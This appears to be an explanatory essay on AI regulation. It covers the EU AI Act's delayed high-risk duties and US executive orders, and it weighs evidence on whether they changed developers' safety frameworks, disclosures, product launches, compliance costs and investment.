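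The other reason was competitiveness. The Commission had promised to cut paperwork across EU law after Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the European economy blamed complicated rules for part of Europe's weakness in technology.

More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's wider package, which also proposed changes to data protection law. They called it a historic rollback of digital rights. They objected that people would wait longer for protection from unfair software and that the Commission had not done a full impact assessment. Governments that had failed to appoint their authorities on time would also benefit from their own delay.

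The lack of standards is the stronger of the two arguments for postponing the duties. A small company would have struggled to prove that its system was accurate enough when nobody had said how to measure accuracy. But this justifies a delay only until the standards are ready, and the new dates apply regardless of when that happens. The Commission had proposed starting the duties sooner if the standards were finished, with the new dates only as a final deadline. The Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but rule out an earlier start.

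The delay also has a lasting effect because the Act exempts older systems. Companies get 16 more months to sell hiring and lending tools that may never have to meet the requirements.

#### What became looser and what became stricter

Besides moving the dates, the amendment softened the duty to train staff in AI literacy, extended relief for small firms to somewhat larger ones, and narrowed the definition of a safety component. It also gave providers of older generative systems four extra months to start marking the systems' output.

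The amendment made other parts of the Act stricter. It banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and it gave the AI Office more systems to supervise.

The Parliament and the Council also rejected some of the Commission's cuts. The Commission wanted to move the duty to promote AI literacy from companies to governments, but lawmakers kept a weaker duty on companies. The Commission also wanted to end the public registration of systems in sensitive areas that their providers consider harmless, but lawmakers kept it. Without registration, outsiders would find it hard to discover that a provider had exempted itself.

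Fazlioglu concludes that the Act's overall structure and risk-based approach are intact. This is true of the text, since the duties for general-purpose models stayed almost unchanged and no risk category disappeared. But the high-risk rules on hiring have never applied, so for a job applicant in Paris the effect so far is the same as if they had been repealed.

### How well the prediction held

As predicted, Biden's order was procedurally easier to repeal than the AI Act was to amend. President Trump revoked the order with one signature in January 2025, and nobody outside the White House had a chance to save parts of it. The EU needed a proposal, months of negotiation and two votes to change part of the Act, which gave critics time to save some of what the Commission wanted to cut.

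An executive order's policies can outlast its repeal, but only where the next president wants them. Trump revoked Biden's order but restored or kept government testing of new models, voluntary promises from developers and safeguards for agencies' own use of AI. He did so because he came to share some of Biden's worries, especially about cyberattacks. He did not share Biden's concern about discrimination or workers' bargaining power, and those parts of the order have not returned.

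The next president will be able to revoke the June 2026 order as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's. The EU could also postpone the high-risk duties again. If the EU worked at the same speed as last time, the Commission would have to propose the delay by late March 2027 to stop the duties from starting that December.

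## Did either change what AI companies did?

Both had some effect, but it was probably smaller than either government hoped. Most clearly, many developers began publishing summaries of their training data once the EU could fine them for not doing so. Safety tests and written safety policies also became more common after 2023, but the largest developers had started both before the AI Act or Biden's order required anything, so it is hard to credit either government with the increase.

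### What companies promised in 2023

On 21 July 2023, three months before the order, Biden hosted Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. The companies made eight voluntary commitments, listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They promised to have both staff and outsiders test their systems before release, share information about risks, protect their model weights and help outsiders report flaws. They also promised to develop watermarks or similar tools, publish what their systems can and cannot do, study harm to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

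The promises that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and the other best models then available, according to the text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*. A company could therefore release a weaker model untested without breaking its promises. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered much the same issues. Biden's order then required companies to share some information about the largest models with the government, but it left the other promises voluntary.

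### How well companies kept their word

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws. They searched for answers in what each company had published by 31 December 2024, three weeks before Trump rescinded the order. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

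The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had joined only five months before the cut-off.

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other signs of origin | 92% | 84% among the eight companies that make audio or visual models |
| Help for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protection of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

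(The paper also gives 22.9% for the protection of weights, but only the lower figure fits its scores for individual companies.)

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may have protected its model weights well without disclosing how. This explanation is less likely for a zero on rewards for finding flaws, because those work only if outsiders know about them. The scoring was also lenient in places. Meta passed on protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

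High scores do not show that the promises changed anything. In 2023 White House officials acknowledged that some companies were already doing some of what they promised, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. Most of the companies already attacked their own models to find flaws. The agreement by all seven to let outside experts test systems before release was new.

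### What companies did after Trump rescinded the order

Trump's decision ended the compulsory reports but left the 2023 promises in place. Companies also kept publishing safety frameworks of the kind the EU's Code now calls for, so the order was evidently not what sustained the practice. The first framework appeared in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and sixteen companies each promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. At least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by late 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) dates more than half of those to 2025, the year the order ended. Many came out around a summit in Paris that February, the deadline the companies had accepted in Seoul.

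Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises in their safety policies to pause on their own if a model came close to their danger limits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, and its grades are the judgements of seven reviewers, but anyone can check this claim by comparing the old and new policies. The US executive order would not have prevented this change, since it never required a company to pause.

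### Who signed the EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission announced 26 signatories of the Code for general-purpose models on 1 August 2025, the day before the Act's duties began (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

Companies that signed the EU code of practice could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The US government accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign. That accusation is too strong, because Meta refused and still does business in Europe.

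Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" and argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, calling other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an overreach. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's main developers, are not on the list of signatories.

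Whether a company signed the Code is a poor guide to its safety record. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral, a full signatory, last of nine developers, while Meta, which did not sign, came fourth. The ranking does not prove that Mistral broke the Code. The grades rest largely on public documents, and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Under the Code, a company sends its safety framework to the AI Office, so Mistral could have one that the reviewers never saw.

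### Safety frameworks before and after August 2025

Much of the Code describes things some developers were already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, an Oxford study, matched the safety measures in a draft of the Code with relevant passages from the policies of more than a dozen companies.

However, no single company did everything. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%. The Code could therefore achieve a good deal just by making each company adopt its competitors' best practices.

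The gaps were largest in how companies make decisions. Nine of the 12 frameworks scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk, and all scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so an outsider could hardly tell whether the company had followed its commitments.

The study measures what companies wrote, not how they behaved. SaferAI, the group behind it, also helped the Emirati company G42 write one of the 12 frameworks, as SaferAI's founder mentioned in a talk (Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*).

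Some companies revised their frameworks soon after the Act's duties began. xAI's version is dated 20 August 2025 and Google DeepMind's 22 September, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025). The timing suggests that the EU had some influence, although xAI had already published a draft in February. In December 2025, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) still found that companies' safety practices fell short of the Code.

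By June 2026 five leading developers had fuller frameworks, which the institute's next edition links to approaching deadlines in the EU and the United States. Some still lacked numerical limits, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. One of the five, Meta, had not signed the Code. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but California's law on large models has also required published frameworks since January 2026, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the EU.

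The size of the improvement is also unknown, because these assessments did not apply the same criteria to the same companies before and after August 2025. Better documents may not mean safer models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain, partly because outsiders have rarely checked whether companies follow them.

#### Information about models

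Stanford HAI found that leading developers became less open about their models in 2025, after becoming more open in 2024. This is disappointing for the EU but does not show that the Act failed. Its duties applied only from August 2025, and most of the documentation it requires goes to the AI Office and business customers, while Stanford HAI measures openness to the public.

Training-data summaries are a better test because companies must publish them. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found only four, plus a similar file from Microsoft. By 7 August, five days after the Commission gained the power to impose fines, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The lab counted another 20 as missing, excluding those for older models, whose providers have until 2027 to publish them.

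The training-data summaries that many companies produced for the EU are the best evidence that the Act changed what companies did. Developers had little commercial reason to reveal their data, and most had ignored the duty to produce summaries while it carried no penalty. California has required some disclosure of training data since January 2026, but that does not explain why so many companies produced the EU's summaries.

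### Do EU rules delay products?

Several AI products have reached Europeans late or not at all. In the best-known cases, the dispute was about data protection or competition law:

| Product | Availability in the EU | Law in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | July 2023, four months after the US and Britain | GDPR |
| Meta AI, an assistant | March 2025, about 18 months after the US | GDPR |
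| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | March 2025, five months after the US | Digital Markets Act |
| Siri AI on the iPhone and iPad | Still unavailable in October 2026 | Digital Markets Act |

Google postponed Bard because Ireland's data protection authority wanted more information about how it protected users' privacy. Meta put off its European launch in June 2024, after the same authority asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. Both delays began before the AI Act entered into force.

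The most recent dispute is over Siri AI, which Apple has delayed in Europe without giving a release date, according to Stan's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026). The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to give competitors equal access. Apple says the Commission's reading of the act would force it to open users' data to any virtual assistant without essential protections. It also says the Commission rejected its plan for a gradual launch over 18 months. According to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026), a Commission spokesman replied that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption and that the decision to withhold the product was "Apple's and Apple's only".

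Both sides agree that the argument is about competition law. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, Apple also promises Siri AI to Europeans on Macs and its headset. The AI Act does not distinguish between phones and laptops, but the Commission has applied the Digital Markets Act's platform rules to the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems and not to the Mac's.

Apple may also gain from the delay. Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg journalist, estimated in October that Europeans would wait at least another five months, and saw the delay as a way to put pressure on the Commission (van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*). His view of Apple's motives is an informed guess, and the company's privacy concern could be real even if he is right.

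People have blamed the AI Act too quickly before. In September 2024 OpenAI released a new voice mode for ChatGPT, but not in the EU, and some commentators suspected that the Act's ban on inferring emotions at work was the reason. But OpenAI also held the feature back in Britain, which is outside the EU, and it released the feature in the EU a month later, before the ban applied.

These cases do not fully rule out the possibility that the Act delays products. They don't cover products that companies quietly dropped, and the most demanding rules, for high-risk systems, have yet to start. If the Act does cause delays, they are more likely to affect sellers of hiring and lending tools than makers of chatbots.

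### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021 and concern high-risk systems. The Commission assumed that an average system would cost €170,000 and that its provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 on having compliance verified. The two add up to between 5% and 9% of the system's cost. A company using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

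The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated much higher costs the same year: €31 billion over five years for the European economy and up to €400,000 for a small firm with a high-risk system. It relied on a study for the Commission in which full compliance cost about €29,000 per system, or 17% of €170,000.

Researchers who had worked on that study objected, pointing out that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5% to 15% of all AI systems, and only to companies that were not already taking any of the required steps. Most of the €400,000 was the cost of setting up a quality-management system, which many firms selling medical devices or machinery already have. The objection is sound for the total cost, but a start-up without such a system could still face a very large bill.

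Neither estimate covers general-purpose models, because the 2021 draft had no rules for them. The largest developers spend so much on training that they are unlikely to leave Europe over the cost of paperwork. Delays, legal uncertainty and the risk of a fine probably matter more to them, but the cost of these is much harder to estimate.

### Do the rules deter investment?

Europe attracts far less AI investment than the United States, but the gap existed before any of the Act's duties began. Mario Draghi's report of September 2024 found that EU companies received 6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, while American companies received 61%.

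Besides regulation, Draghi blamed a shortage of venture capital, electricity prices two to three times those in the United States, and a single market still divided by national laws. A start-up that needs hundreds of millions of euros for chips and power would have these problems even if the EU repealed the Act.

However, investors can react to a law before it applies, and there is good evidence that an earlier EU law, the GDPR, discouraged new products. Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that the GDPR led about a third of apps to leave Google's app store, while the number of new apps fell by half. The GDPR covers almost every business that handles personal data, so its effect was probably broader than the AI Act's will be. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the rules for general-purpose models began to apply. One successful company proves little, but the rules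 evidently did not stop every European model developer from raising money.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe. Other governments may copy the rules, and companies may follow them everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than two. Whether companies do so depends on how easily they can make a separate version for Europe.

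Training one large model for Europeans and another for everyone else would be expensive. If a developer filters pirated books out of the training data or protects the weights better because of EU rules, users everywhere get the same model. The leading developers also each publish a single safety framework for the whole company. A Brussels effect is plausible in both cases, and Campos presented the Code in 2025 as a step towards a global standard. But the companies had begun writing their safety frameworks without the EU, so the frameworks' worldwide scope is weak evidence that they adopted European rules.

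Companies can vary notices, labels, content filters and other features around a model by country much more easily than they can vary the model itself. Apple can withhold Siri AI by region and even by device. In January 2026, when X restricted Grok's ability to undress people in pictures, it said some of the blocks would apply only where such images were illegal.

#### Did American states copy the EU?

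California's law on large models shows the influence of Biden's order more clearly than the EU's influence. It uses the order's compute threshold rather than the EU's, and it counts operations the same way the order does.

California's law, like the Code, requires companies to write a safety framework. The Code came out two months before the governor signed the law, but legislators could equally have taken the idea from the companies or from the Seoul summit. California requires companies to publish their frameworks, while the Code requires them to send theirs to the AI Office. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

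Colorado's 2024 law on AI in decisions such as hiring is closer to the AI Act. It regulates "high-risk" systems and divides duties between their developers and "deployers". Like the EU, Colorado postponed its law before the duties began.
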